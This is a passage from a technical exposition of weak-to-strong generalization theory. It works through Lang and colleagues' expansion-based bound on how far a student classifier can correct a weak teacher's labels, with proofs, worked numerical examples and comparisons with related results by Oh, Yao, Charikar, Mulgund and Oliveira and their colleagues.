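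Early stopping can have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for simple artificial data. Each input consists of random noise and two patterns that depend on the label. Patterns are either easy or hard, and a hard pattern can appear with a plus or minus sign under the same label. The teacher is linear, so what it might learn from one sign cancels what it might learn from the other. On inputs with only hard patterns, any linear teacher is right exactly half the time. The student is a small neural network whose units respond only to positive signals, so different units can learn the two signs.

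As in the model of Shin and colleagues, the student learns the hard patterns from inputs that also contain an easy one. But Oh and colleagues track this learning through gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the network's weights. They prove that, with enough data, the student at some early point in training gives the true label to every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. On the training examples, b and g are then both 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong. Its error on new inputs is also close to zero.

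In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, the teacher was 85.1 per cent accurate. A student trained on 20,000 examples came close to perfect accuracy on new inputs when it still agreed with only about 85 per cent of the weak labels. Further training increased this agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. Oh and colleagues observed this but did not prove it.

With less data, the noise in each example matters more, and the student can fit every weak label by memorising that noise. Oh and colleagues prove that this is not always harmful. If the student has also learned the hard patterns, the memorised noise makes little difference on new inputs, because their noise is different. In the simulation, a student with 2,000 examples was more accurate than its teacher, while one with 75 examples was not. A student can therefore fit the training labels perfectly and still correct its teacher, provided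 that it disagrees with the teacher on new inputs. This is why the expansion theorems define d and ρ over the whole population.

The simulation illustrates the theorems but does not meet their conditions. They require the number of dimensions to be larger than the square of the number of examples used to train the teacher, but the simulation had 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples. A further test used pairs of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard to see, and the task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. The student's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points below the teacher's with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the standard deviation of the student's accuracy over five runs was between 1.2 and 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

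If two inputs are neighbours when they share a pattern with the same sign, neighbours in this model always belong to the same class. A student that is right on almost all inputs must then give the same label to nearly all pairs of neighbours. The result therefore shows that training produces the consistency that the expansion theorems assume, though it covers only one kind of data and one small network.

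### Pretraining

The student of Oh and colleagues starts from random weights, so a student can correct its teacher without any pretraining. But for large language models, pretraining may well be the main source of consistency. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies its role with a theory and a large set of experiments.

In their theoretical model, the label depends on a single hidden direction in a space of many dimensions, and the student has to find that direction from the teacher's labels. The dependence has no linear or quadratic trend to help the student find it. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the true one. With an amount of data proportional to the number of dimensions, it makes essentially no progress, even when trained on true labels. Yao and colleagues take this result from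 Jones-McCormick and colleagues (2025).

Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where training on the teacher's labels moves it towards the truth. They prove that the student then stays in this region, and that an upper bound on its expected distance from the truth falls towards a limit that depends partly on the teacher's bias.

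The theorem does not by itself prove that the student beats its teacher. The teacher's direction fits the weak labels exactly, so training would not move a student already there. If the teacher lies inside the region, the theorem's inequalities imply that the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth is at least twice the teacher's. The bound can therefore show that the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher only when the teacher lies outside the region.

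Yao and colleagues tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each version as a student on labels from a model with about one billion parameters. One task was to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful, and the other was to predict which was less harmful. The earliest students did badly, including those from roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia. Later students did better, until performance levelled off with some fluctuation. The teacher and the method stayed the same for each model, so the improvement must come from what the student had learned in pretraining.

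Yao and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from each version's internal representation. This measure predicted the student's accuracy better than the model's pretraining loss did, and for Pythia on the harmlessness task it accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. But a close relationship is expected, because the student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. The result fits the idea that pretraining places inputs with the same label close together, which would make a linear student consistent across them. A direct test would require choosing a neighbour relation in advance and measuring γ for each saved version.

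## The correction theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues assumes expansion from good points to bad ones and a student that treats most neighbours alike. It then gives an upper bound on the student's true error e in terms of its weak error d. The theorem has a full version and a simpler, looser one.

### The full theorem

Take the weakly labelled inputs of one true class, with a teacher error α above 0 and below one half. Fix a neighbour relation, a tolerance η and a student class F. The theorem has two conditions:

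- The sets of good points at which some classifier in F is right and η-robust satisfy (c, q, η)-robust expansion into the bad points, for some c above 0.
- The student belongs to F, and the inputs at which it disagrees with the weak label or is not η-robust make up at most a share 1 − q − α of the class.

If both hold, and ρ is the share of the class at which the student is not η-robust, then

**e ≤ [d − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).**

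Suppose a class has 1,000 equally likely negative reviews, of which 200 are bad points. Let c = 0.5 and q = 0.3. A student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the weak label on 135 reviews. The second condition allows up to 500 disagreements, so the student qualifies. c′ is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and the bound is (0.135 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.145. The student therefore makes at most 145 mistakes, compared with the teacher's 200.

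Training reduces the first term in the numerator, d. The second term shows the effect of expansion. If c were 0, c′ would also be 0, and the formula would reduce to the naive bound e ≤ d + α. As c rises to 1, so does c′, and the bound falls. The third term raises the bound to account for inconsistency.

The denominator is less than 1, so it magnifies the numerator. It accounts for the student having fewer correct labels to pass on to the bad points when it makes more errors. In the example, each extra percentage point of disagreement with the teacher raises the bound by about 1.3 points.

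Rearranging the formula shows when it guarantees an improvement on the teacher. The bound is below α exactly when

d + 2c′αρ < 2c′α(1 − α).

For a fully robust student in the example, this means a weak error below about 0.178.

### The proof for a fully robust student

We begin with η = 0 and ρ = 0, so the student gives every input in the class the same label as all its neighbours. As before, g and b are the shares of good and bad points, respectively, that the student labels correctly.

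We first check that the student has kept enough correct labels for the expansion condition to apply. Every good point that it gets wrong is a disagreement with the teacher. These points make up (1 − α)(1 − g) of the class, so the second condition gives

(1 − α)(1 − g) ≤ 1 − q − α.

Dividing by 1 − α and rearranging gives g ≥ q/(1 − α), which is more than q whenever q is above 0. In the example, the student can get at most 500 of the 800 good points wrong, so it gets at least 300 right. That is 37.5 per cent of the good points, which is above the 30 per cent threshold for expansion to apply.

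Let V be the set of good points that the student gets right. The student is robust at all of them, so V is one of the sets that must expand. Its neighbours therefore include more than a fraction cg of the bad points. If the student gets 760 of the 800 good points right, g is 0.95, and the neighbours of V include more than 95 of the 200 bad points.

Consistency then carries the correct label across. Take a bad point x with a neighbour x′ in V. The student gives both the same label, and this label is correct for x′. Since x and x′ belong to the same true class, it is also correct for x. The student has therefore corrected every bad point that V reaches, and

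**b ≥ cg.**

This inequality already shows that the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes. To turn it into a bound on e, we use the student's accuracy on the whole class, which is

1 − e = (1 − α)g + αb.

Solving this for g and substituting the result into b ≥ cg gives

(1 − α)b ≥ c(1 − e − αb),

and collecting the terms in b gives b ≥ c′(1 − e). This is where c′ comes from: c relates the corrected share to accuracy on the good points, while c′ relates it to accuracy on the whole class.

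The accounting identity from the first section, which becomes an inequality with more than two labels, says that e ≤ d + α − 2αb. With the new lower bound on b, it becomes

e ≤ d + α − 2c′α(1 − e).

The true error now appears on both sides. Moving it to the left and dividing by 1 − 2c′α, which is positive when c is at most 1, gives the theorem for ρ = 0.

If the student in the example made 200 mistakes, as many as its teacher, its accuracy would be 0.8, so it would have to correct at least 44 per cent of the bad points. With d = 0.135, the accounting identity would then limit it to about 157 mistakes, which contradicts the assumption of 200. Only totals of up to 145 avoid such a contradiction.

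The same argument limits how closely a consistent student can fit the weak labels. Each good label that it loses is a disagreement, and the labels it keeps force it to correct bad points, which also creates disagreements. Adding the two gives

d ≥ (1 − α)(1 − g) + cαg.

For c at most 1, the right side is smallest when g = 1, so d is at least cα. In the example, a fully robust student that meets the conditions must disagree with the teacher on at least 10 per cent of the class. The theorem guarantees an improvement if the student disagrees on less than 17.8 per cent. If training pushes d below 10 per cent, the student must have become inconsistent somewhere.

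### A slip in the published proof

The first step above differs from the one in Lang and colleagues' proof. Converting a share of the class into a share of the good points requires dividing by 1 − α, but their proof multiplies by it. The slip is in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version.

In the example, the paper's line would imply that V contains at least 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent, of the good points. The corrected bound is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. This is still above q = 0.3, so expansion applies and the rest of the proof holds.

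The case q = 0 needs separate treatment, because the corrected line then proves only g ≥ 0, not the lemma's g > 0. A student that gets every input in the class wrong disagrees with a two-label teacher on exactly the good points, a share 1 − α, so it meets the second condition with an empty V. The theorem still holds, because g = 0 for this student and b ≥ cg therefore requires only that b ≥ 0.

The corrected step also shows that the second condition is stricter than necessary. The proof requires only that the good points at which the student is wrong or not robust make up less than (1 − q)(1 − α) of the class. The stated condition also counts the bad points that the student corrects. In the earlier ten-point class with q = 3/4, the stated limit of 0.05 excludes every student that corrects any error, although the proof holds for a fully robust student that corrects both errors and keeps all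 eight good labels.

### Where inconsistency enters

Suppose the student is not robust at a share ρ of the class. We redefine V as the set of good points at which the student is both right and robust. The first step still works, because the second condition already counts inputs at which the student is not robust. Expansion then gives b ≥ cv, where v is the share of good points in V and may be smaller than g.

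To find the size of V, start with all the inputs that the student gets right, a share 1 − e of the class. Remove the corrected bad points, which make up αb, and then any inputs at which the student is not robust, which make up at most ρ. What remains is in V, so V fills at least 1 − e − αb − ρ of the class. Repeating the earlier substitution gives

b ≥ c′(1 − e − ρ),

and inserting this into the accounting inequality adds 2c′αρ to the numerator. If the student in the example were not robust at 2 per cent of inputs, with d unchanged, the bound would rise from 0.145 to 0.151.

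This deduction is often larger than necessary, because only good points that the student labels correctly but not robustly reduce V, whereas ρ also counts bad points and inputs that the student gets wrong. In their proof, Lang and colleagues track the bad points that the student corrects but not robustly, then drop them near the end to get a simpler formula.

If η > 0, the robust expansion lemma in the previous section guarantees that V still reaches more than a fraction cv of the bad points through links with equal labels, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

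If we know only γ, the student's average rate of disagreement with neighbours, we can replace ρ with its upper bound, γ/η. The second condition then holds if d + γ/η is at most 1 − q − α.

### The simplified theorem

In the main text of their paper, Lang and colleagues give a version without c′, for η = 0:

**e ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).**

It requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α), which is 0.45 in the example. It also requires that the inputs at which the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class, which is 0.275 in the example. The fully robust student meets both conditions, and its bound is 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.185, compared with 0.145 from the full theorem.

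The number 3/2 comes from requiring the student to keep at least three quarters of the good labels. We saw that a fully robust student has a weak error of at least (1 − α)(1 − g) + cαg, which falls as g rises. At g = 3/4 this expression equals (1 − α + 3cα)/4, the limit in the theorem. A student within the limit therefore keeps at least three quarters of the good labels, so it corrects at least a fraction 3c/4 of the bad points. Substituting b ≥ 3c/4 into e ≤ d + α − 2αb gives the simplified bound with ρ = 0.

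Lang and colleagues also prove a version for any share Δ, not just three quarters, in which 2cΔ replaces 3c/2 and the limit on d becomes (1 − α)(1 − Δ) + cαΔ. They chose 3/4 because it was small enough for the student in their experiment to meet the limit. For the student in our example, the limit allows Δ up to 0.95, and that value brings the bound back to 0.145.

The last term of the simplified theorem is unnecessary under the theorem's own conditions. Every good point outside V is either wrong or not robust, and every corrected bad point is a disagreement. The limit on the combined share therefore means that V contains at least three quarters of the good points, whatever the value of ρ. This again gives b ≥ 3c/4, and so e ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) without the last term. The version for general Δ differs because its limit involving Δ applies to d alone.

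### The co-training bound as a special case

With c = 1, q = 0 and ρ = 0, c′ is also 1, and the full theorem becomes

**e ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α).**

Lang and colleagues show that this is the relation between weak and true error that Blum and Mitchell obtained for conditionally independent views. To recover this relation, we call two inputs neighbours if they look identical in the view that the student uses, such as two web pages with the same links. The student then gives neighbours the same label, so it is robust everywhere.

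Because the views are independent, good and bad points in the same class have the same distribution of links. A student that uses only the links is therefore right equally often on both, so b = g.

With two labels, the bound is then an equality. The student's error is e on the good points and on the bad points alike. It disagrees with the teacher where it is wrong on a good point or right on a bad one, so

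d = (1 − α)e + α(1 − e).

Solving for e gives the formula above. For example, if α = 0.2 and d = 0.26, then e = 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. A perfect student has d = α, and no student that uses only the links can have a lower weak error.

The general theorem uses the same argument but allows the views to be dependent, or the student to use the whole input. It also allows small sets not to expand and the student to be inconsistent at some inputs. As a result, b is no longer equal to g, and we know only that b is at least a certain fraction of g.

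### Inputs without a weak label

The correction theorem covers only inputs that the teacher labelled. For the rest, Lang and colleagues use a similar argument based on expansion from a class's unlabelled inputs into its good points.

Let u be the share of these unlabelled inputs at which the student is wrong and robust. If u is above q, this set reaches more than a fraction cu of the good points, and the student gets all of those wrong too. Each is a disagreement with the teacher, so d is at least c(1 − α)u. We can count every unlabelled input at which the student is not robust as a mistake. The student's error on the unlabelled inputs is then at most

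ρ_T + max{q, d/(c(1 − α))},

where ρ_T is the share of them at which it is not robust.

A tighter theorem adds a second expansion condition. The unlabelled inputs that the student gets right must also reach enough bad points, where the correct label creates further disagreements. For a fully robust student and the same factor c in both directions, the bound is then the larger of q and

(d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)),

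as long as d is below c(1 − q − α). With α = 0.2, c = 0.5, q = 0.1 and d = 0.135, the first theorem limits the error on unlabelled inputs to 0.338 and the second to 0.117. Independent views again give (d − α)/(1 − 2α), so in that case the same bound applies whether or not the teacher labelled the input.

### From a training sample to the population

Every quantity in these theorems is a probability over all possible inputs, so none depends on the number of training examples. Lang and colleagues separate the question of how the true error relates to the weak error across the population from the question of how far the weak error on the training examples can differ from d. Their theorem addresses the first question through expansion and consistency.

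They leave the second question to standard results, since the answer hardly depends on where the labels came from. The papers on co-training and self-training do the same. For instance, Wei and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both apply Wei and Ma's (2019) result for deep networks.

Suppose the student in the example disagrees with 12 per cent of its training labels, and a generalization result shows with 95 per cent confidence that d is at most 1.5 percentage points higher. Then d is at most 0.135, and the theorem gives e ≤ 0.145 with the same confidence. We would need a separate argument of this kind for ρ, because consistency around the training examples does not guarantee consistency elsewhere.

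The bound is also difficult to apply because the theorem treats each true class separately, or any smaller group of inputs that share a true label, such as negative reviews of horror films. The weak labels do not tell us exactly which reviews are truly negative. Without true labels, we can measure how often the student disagrees with its teacher overall, but not within a true class.

The simplified bound partly avoids this problem. It adds d with a coefficient of 1 in every class, so averaging it over the classes leaves only the overall weak error, which we can measure. But each class must still meet the conditions, and estimating α and c still requires true labels.

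### Finding a student that meets the conditions

The theorem applies to any student that meets its conditions, however we obtained it, but it does not show that training will produce one. Expansion limits what a consistent student can do, but it doesn't guarantee that F contains a student with low enough weak error in every class.

For example, suppose F contains only the classifier that labels every review negative. This student is perfectly consistent. It makes no mistakes in the negative class and can easily meet both conditions there. But it disagrees with a two-label teacher on every good point in the positive class. These points make up a share 1 − α of the class, which is over the limit for any q above 0. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for positive reviews, and the student gets all of them wrong.

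If F contains both a suitable student and an exact copy of the teacher, a procedure that minimises d alone will select the copy over the student.

Lang and colleagues suggest finding a neighbour relation and a student class that expand well together, then minimising disagreement with the weak labels while keeping the student as robust as possible. They do not develop this into a training method. Wei and colleagues' objective is one way to balance low disagreement and robustness.

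## How tight the bounds are, and how they compare

For a student that is robust everywhere in a class, the correction theorem gives

**e ≤ [d − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).**

With two labels, some student models make exactly as many mistakes as the bound allows, so no formula that uses only α, d and c can give a smaller upper bound.

### A student that reaches the limit

The proof combines b ≥ cg, which comes from expansion, with e ≤ d + α − 2αb, which comes from the accounting. With two labels, the second inequality is an equality, so the bound is exact whenever b = cg.

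We can build such a student for the earlier class of 1,000 reviews, with 800 good points, 200 bad points and c = 0.5. We split the points into two groups, one with 760 good and 95 bad points and the other with the remaining 40 good and 105 bad points. We link the points within each group to one another, with no links between the groups. The student labels the larger group correctly and the smaller group wrongly, so it always gives neighbours the same label.

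The student keeps 95 per cent of the good labels, and those points reach 47.5 per cent of the bad points, a ratio of 0.5. It disagrees with the teacher on 95 reviews it corrected and 40 it spoiled, so d = 0.135. It gets 145 reviews wrong, made up of the 40 it spoiled and 105 it left uncorrected. Its error rate is therefore 0.145, which equals the bound for these values.

Adding a perfect student to the class F does not change this. The perfect student's set of good points reaches every bad point, so the smallest ratio in F is still 0.5. Training on the weak labels also favours the flawed student, because the perfect one has a weak error of 0.2.

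### What the theorem can certify

We saw in the proof that a fully robust student cannot bring d below αc. The bound rises with d, so its lowest value is α(1 − c), at d = αc. The largest reduction in errors that the theorem can guarantee is therefore a fraction c of the teacher's errors. However well the training goes, the theorem can guarantee that a student makes at most half as many mistakes as its teacher only if c is at least 0.5.

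The theorem guarantees an improvement only if d is below 2α(1 − α)c′. This upper limit is always less than twice the minimum, αc, so the useful range of d is narrow. The table gives this range for α = 0.2.

| Expansion factor c | Smallest possible d | Lowest certifiable error | Improvement certified if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.178 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.253 |
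| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.320 |

A perfect student disagrees with the teacher on every bad point, so d = α = 0.2. When c = 0.5, d is above the limit of 0.178, and the theorem bounds the student's error at 0.229, which is worse than the teacher's. The bound is still correct, because another student with the same α, c and d could correct about 86 of the teacher's labels and spoil about 114 that were right. The theorem guarantees that a perfect student improves on its teacher only when c is above (1 − α)/(2 − 3α), which is 0.57 here.

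### Where the bound is loose

The bound can be well above a particular student's true error, partly because c is the smallest ratio over the whole student class, and the trained student's ratio may be much higher. In the ten-point class from the section on expansion, c is 2/3 when we consider all sets of more than three good points. The bound for an all-correct student is then 0.16. But this student's own set contains all eight good points and reaches both bad ones, so its ratio is 1, and using that ratio would lower the bound to 0.

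Even the student's own ratio may understate b, because the theorem counts only the corrections that the neighbour links force. If the student also corrects bad points that have no good neighbours, those corrections lower e without raising c.

A third label can loosen the bound further, because the student and teacher can then give different wrong labels to the same point. Suppose the student with 145 mistakes gives a third label to 30 of the bad points it gets wrong. Its true error is unchanged, but d rises from 0.135 to 0.165 and the bound rises from 0.145 to 0.184.

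Non-robust points also add slack, because the deduction for ρ in the proof includes all of them, not just those that are good points the student labels correctly.

### The film-review measurements

Lang and colleagues calculated the bound for the two-word teacher on the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The teacher labels only 6 per cent of the reviews. They trained the linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings five times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the labelled training reviews. They used the other 20 per cent, with weak labels only, to decide when to stop training.

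Each of the five runs produced one set of good points that the student labelled correctly. The reported c is the lowest ratio among these sets, with GPT-4 rewrites as the neighbours, and the reported d is the highest across the runs. The simplified and naive bounds in the table all use these values and ρ = 0.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
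| Expansion factor c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Weak error d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Naive bound, d + α | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Simplified bound | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Full bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Reported worst error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the full bound is less than half the teacher's error, and the student corrected its teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the worst student was less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases.

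That conclusion is a little too strong. An upper bound of 0.37 is consistent with an error of 0.35, but also with 0.10, so it doesn't predict failure. On average over five runs, the student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on positive reviews (69.1 per cent against 67.1), though the standard deviation was 4.6 points. Two classes are also too few to establish that the bound tracks correction in general.

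The result for negative reviews does not depend on a precise value of c, because any c above about 0.58 would certify an improvement with the same α and d. For positive reviews, c would have to be above 0.56, but the measured value was 0.50. The true minimum for the class may be lower in both cases, since c came from a search over only five trained students.

The full and simplified bounds are almost equal for positive reviews because the disagreement d is 0.29, just below the simplified theorem's limit of 0.2905, where the two formulas coincide. Non-robust reviews count towards the same limit, so there is almost no room for them.

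### What the measurements leave open

Lang and colleagues give 0.04 as the worst observed error on negative reviews in five runs, but elsewhere they report an average error of 0.045 on these reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.014. At least one of the runs behind that average must have had an error of 0.05 or more. The two figures may come from different runs or different reviews. If they come from the same ones, the worst error was at or slightly above the bound of 0.05.

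A student can exceed the bound because the calculation ignores non-robust points. If c stayed at 0.85 when measured on robust points alone, the theorem would still guarantee an improvement on negative reviews for ρ as high as 0.26. But Lang and colleagues did not measure ρ, and c might well be different on robust points.

Without robustness, the measured c only compares the student's accuracy on rewritten bad reviews with its accuracy on real good ones, so the bound uses the student's accuracy on rewrites to estimate its accuracy on the originals. The reported d and e imply that b/g was about 0.89 for negative reviews and 0.53 for positive ones, assuming the worst d and the worst e came from the same run. These ratios are close to the measured 0.85 and 0.50, which is why the bounds are close to the observed errors.

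The minimum d ≥ αc is a partial check on the assumption that ρ = 0. An exact copy of the teacher would fail it, with a measured c of 1 and a weak error of 0, and for negative reviews the formula would give an impossible error bound of −0.14. The SentenceBERT students pass, with weak errors of 0.12 and 0.29 against minimums of 0.09 and 0.16. Their weak errors are therefore compatible with robustness but don't establish it.

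For the reviews the teacher did not label, Lang and colleagues measured expansion into both the good and the bad points of the class.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion into good points | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion into bad points | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound from good points alone | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Bound from both | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Reported worst error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

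The third row follows from the looser theorem for unlabelled inputs, which would not guarantee that the student does better than a coin toss. Using both kinds of expansion brings the bound well below one half. But for negative reviews this bound is very sensitive to the measurements. If the expansion into good points were 0.15 instead of 0.16, the rounded figures would give a bound of about 0.47 instead of 0.35. Here too, the calculation leaves out non-robust points.

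### Expansion in the other direction

The denoising theorem of Wei and colleagues uses expansion from bad points to good ones. Lang and colleagues restate a general version of it in their own terms, which makes the two approaches comparable:

**e ≤ 2(qα + ρ) + d − α.**

This bound requires c to exceed α/(1 − α). It also requires the inputs where the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust to make up at most a fraction α + q[c(1 − α) − α] of the class. Here c and q now refer to sets of bad points.

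If ρ = 0, the two error bounds differ only in the lower bound they use for b. Bad-to-good expansion implies that the student shares at most a fraction q of the teacher's mistakes, so b is at least 1 − q. Substituting this into e ≤ d + α − 2αb gives the formula above. Good-to-bad expansion gives b ≥ cg instead. When both theorems apply, we can use whichever gives the smaller bound on the error.

For the all-correct student in the ten-point class, the bad-to-good bound is 0, which is better than the good-to-bad bound of 0.16. Every set of bad points in this class expands by at least 0.5, twice the threshold of 0.25, and we can take q = 0. The student's weak error is 0.2, exactly the amount allowed.

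In the film-review experiment, the good-to-bad bound does better. For positive reviews, the measured bad-to-good factor was 0.32, below the threshold of 0.49, so the bad-to-good bound does not apply. For negative reviews, the factor was 0.17, just above the threshold of 0.12, so the bound can apply. The student's weak error of 0.12 is slightly more than the teacher's error, so q must be at least about 0.24 for the bound to cover the student. This gives a bad-to-good bound of 0.06, compared with a good-to-bad bound of 0.05.

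The difference becomes much larger if the student is not robust everywhere. Suppose it is not robust at 1 per cent of the negative reviews, and that it agrees with the teacher on all of these. The bad-to-good bound then requires q to be about 0.48 and rises to 0.14, which is above the teacher's error. The good-to-bad bound rises only from 0.050 to 0.052. The bad-to-good bound is therefore sensitive to small failures of robustness when its factor is close to the threshold.

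Lang and colleagues also compare the two theorems for co-training with independent views, where c = 1 in both directions and every set expands. They set q = 0, and the bad-to-good theorem then covers only students with d at most α, which in this setting means only perfect students. They consider this a weakness of the theorem, since no finite sample can guarantee a perfect student.

But the theorem allows a larger q. If every set expands, then so does every set above any chosen size. Taking q = (d − α)/(1 − 2α) makes a student with a higher d qualify, and the bound becomes

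2α(d − α)/(1 − 2α) + d − α = (d − α)/(1 − 2α).

Blum and Mitchell obtained this same bound, and the good-to-bad theorem reproduces it. The theorem's only advantage here is that it doesn't require choosing q separately.

Besides working with any c above 0, the good-to-bad theorem has the practical advantage that we need to know the good-to-bad expansion only to calculate the bound. The original form of Wei and colleagues' theorem needs the expansion factor during training, to set the weights in the objective.

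### When the gain equals the disagreement

Other results relate the student's gain directly to its disagreement with the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved one for numerical labels in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student chooses a function, typically linear, on top of a fixed representation to minimise its average squared difference from the teacher's labels. They call the remaining difference the misfit. Under two assumptions, the student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the misfit. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 0.5 and the misfit is 0.2, the student's squared error is at most 0.3.

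The first assumption is that the student can represent the true function. The second is that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. For example, the set of all linear functions on a given representation is convex.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. The student is the point in its set closest to the teacher. The set also contains the truth and the straight line from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between this line and the line to the teacher were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would reach a point closer to the teacher, but the student is already the closest point in the set. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from teacher to truth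 is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to truth and from student to teacher. If the set contains all linear functions, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a finite number of examples. If the student's best possible squared error is ε, the inequality has an added error term proportional to √ε, and others that shrink with the inverse fourth root of the number of examples. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit.

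This seems to conflict with the expansion bound, which gets worse as disagreement grows. The accounting for two labels shows why it does not. The student's corrections and its spoiled labels both count as disagreement, but spoiled labels reduce its gain. Therefore

**α − e = d − 2(1 − α)(1 − g).**

The gain equals d if and only if the student spoils no good point (g = 1). Otherwise, it is d minus twice the share of the class that the student spoils. The student with 145 mistakes has d = 0.135 and spoils 4 per cent of the class, so its gain is 0.135 − 0.08 = 0.055. With more than two possible labels, the gain is also less than d when student and teacher make different mistakes on the same input.

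At its lowest point, the expansion bound also gives a gain equal to the disagreement d. A robust student that keeps every good label and makes only the corrections that expansion requires has d = αc and e = α(1 − c), so its gain is d. Any disagreement above αc may include good labels that the student has made wrong, and the bound has to allow for them. In the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the misfit is what remains after the student has fitted the teacher as closely as it can, so a large misfit means that much of the teacher's error lies outside what the student can represent.

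Their theorem does not apply to classifiers that output a single label, because it requires a convex set and these classifiers do not form one. If we code two labels as 0 and 1, averaging two classifiers gives 0.5 wherever they disagree, which is not a label. With this coding, the average squared difference between two classifiers is their rate of disagreement, so if the theorem did apply, it would imply that the student makes no errors where the teacher was right.

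The film-review results show that a student's gain can differ widely from its rate of disagreement with the weak labels. On negative reviews, the student disagreed with 12 per cent of the labels and reduced the error by 7 percentage points. On positive reviews, it disagreed with 29 per cent, and its error rose by 2 points.

### Extensions to classification

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the geometric argument to classifiers that output probabilities. The error is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is high when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on which set comes first. The result requires the student's probabilities to come first, whereas ordinary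 training on a teacher's labels puts the teacher's first. If the student minimises this reversed divergence over a convex set that contains the true probabilities, its cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

Classifiers with a linear final layer do not form a convex set once a function converts their scores into probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. In experiments on text and images, the gain tracked the misfit even with k around 100.

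A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee fewer wrong labels. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct label of each of two reviews, and the student assigns 0.99 and 0.45. The total cross-entropy falls from 1.02 to 0.81, but the student gets the second review wrong. The theorem also assumes true probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, while Lang and colleagues assume that every input has one certain label. So the two results bound different quantities, and neither implies the other.

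*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption by averaging over random teachers and students. The gain then depends on the expected misfit, provided that the student's predictions are close to the average of the teachers that could have produced that student. This condition again replaces expansion with an assumption about what the student learns. With squared error, a student that predicts the teachers' average avoids individual teachers' deviations from it, so its expected error is lower than the teachers' by exactly the average squared size of those deviations.

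### A bound from a model of the data

Another approach is to specify the data and the networks in enough detail to calculate the errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) does this for two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, where training changes only the output weights. Inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and labels are numbers. The teacher has a limited number of units but learns from the true labels as well as its size allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the teacher's labels.

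This student can represent everything the teacher can, so if training continues indefinitely, it reproduces the teacher exactly, and both the misfit and the gain are 0. Any improvement comes from stopping early. The student learns the simple components of the teacher's function much earlier than the complicated ones. If the true function is simple and the teacher's errors lie mostly in complicated components, then at some point in training the student will have learned most of the true function but little of the teacher's error.

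Oliveira and Paquette scale the true function so that its average square is 1. They then prove that at every stopping time

**student error ≥ (teacher error)².**

A teacher error of 0.01 allows a student error of 0.0001 at best. A suitable stopping time provably achieves this order of improvement when the true function consists of components of a single degree of complexity. For instance, suppose the inputs have n dimensions, the true function has degree 2 and the teacher has about n³ units. The teacher's error then falls in proportion to 1/n and the student's in proportion to 1/n².

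These results concern formulas that approximate the errors of the random networks. To extend them to the networks themselves, Oliveira and Paquette assume that the approximation becomes exact as n grows, and their simulations support this assumption. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) had already proved a similar lower limit directly for the networks.

The lowest error the expansion theorem can certify is α(1 − c), which is proportional to the teacher's error α if c is fixed. For it to certify a quadratic improvement, 1 − c would have to shrink along with α, so a better teacher's remaining mistakes would also need to be better connected to its correct labels. The two errors are not comparable, because the expansion theorem's is a share of wrong labels and the other is an average squared difference.

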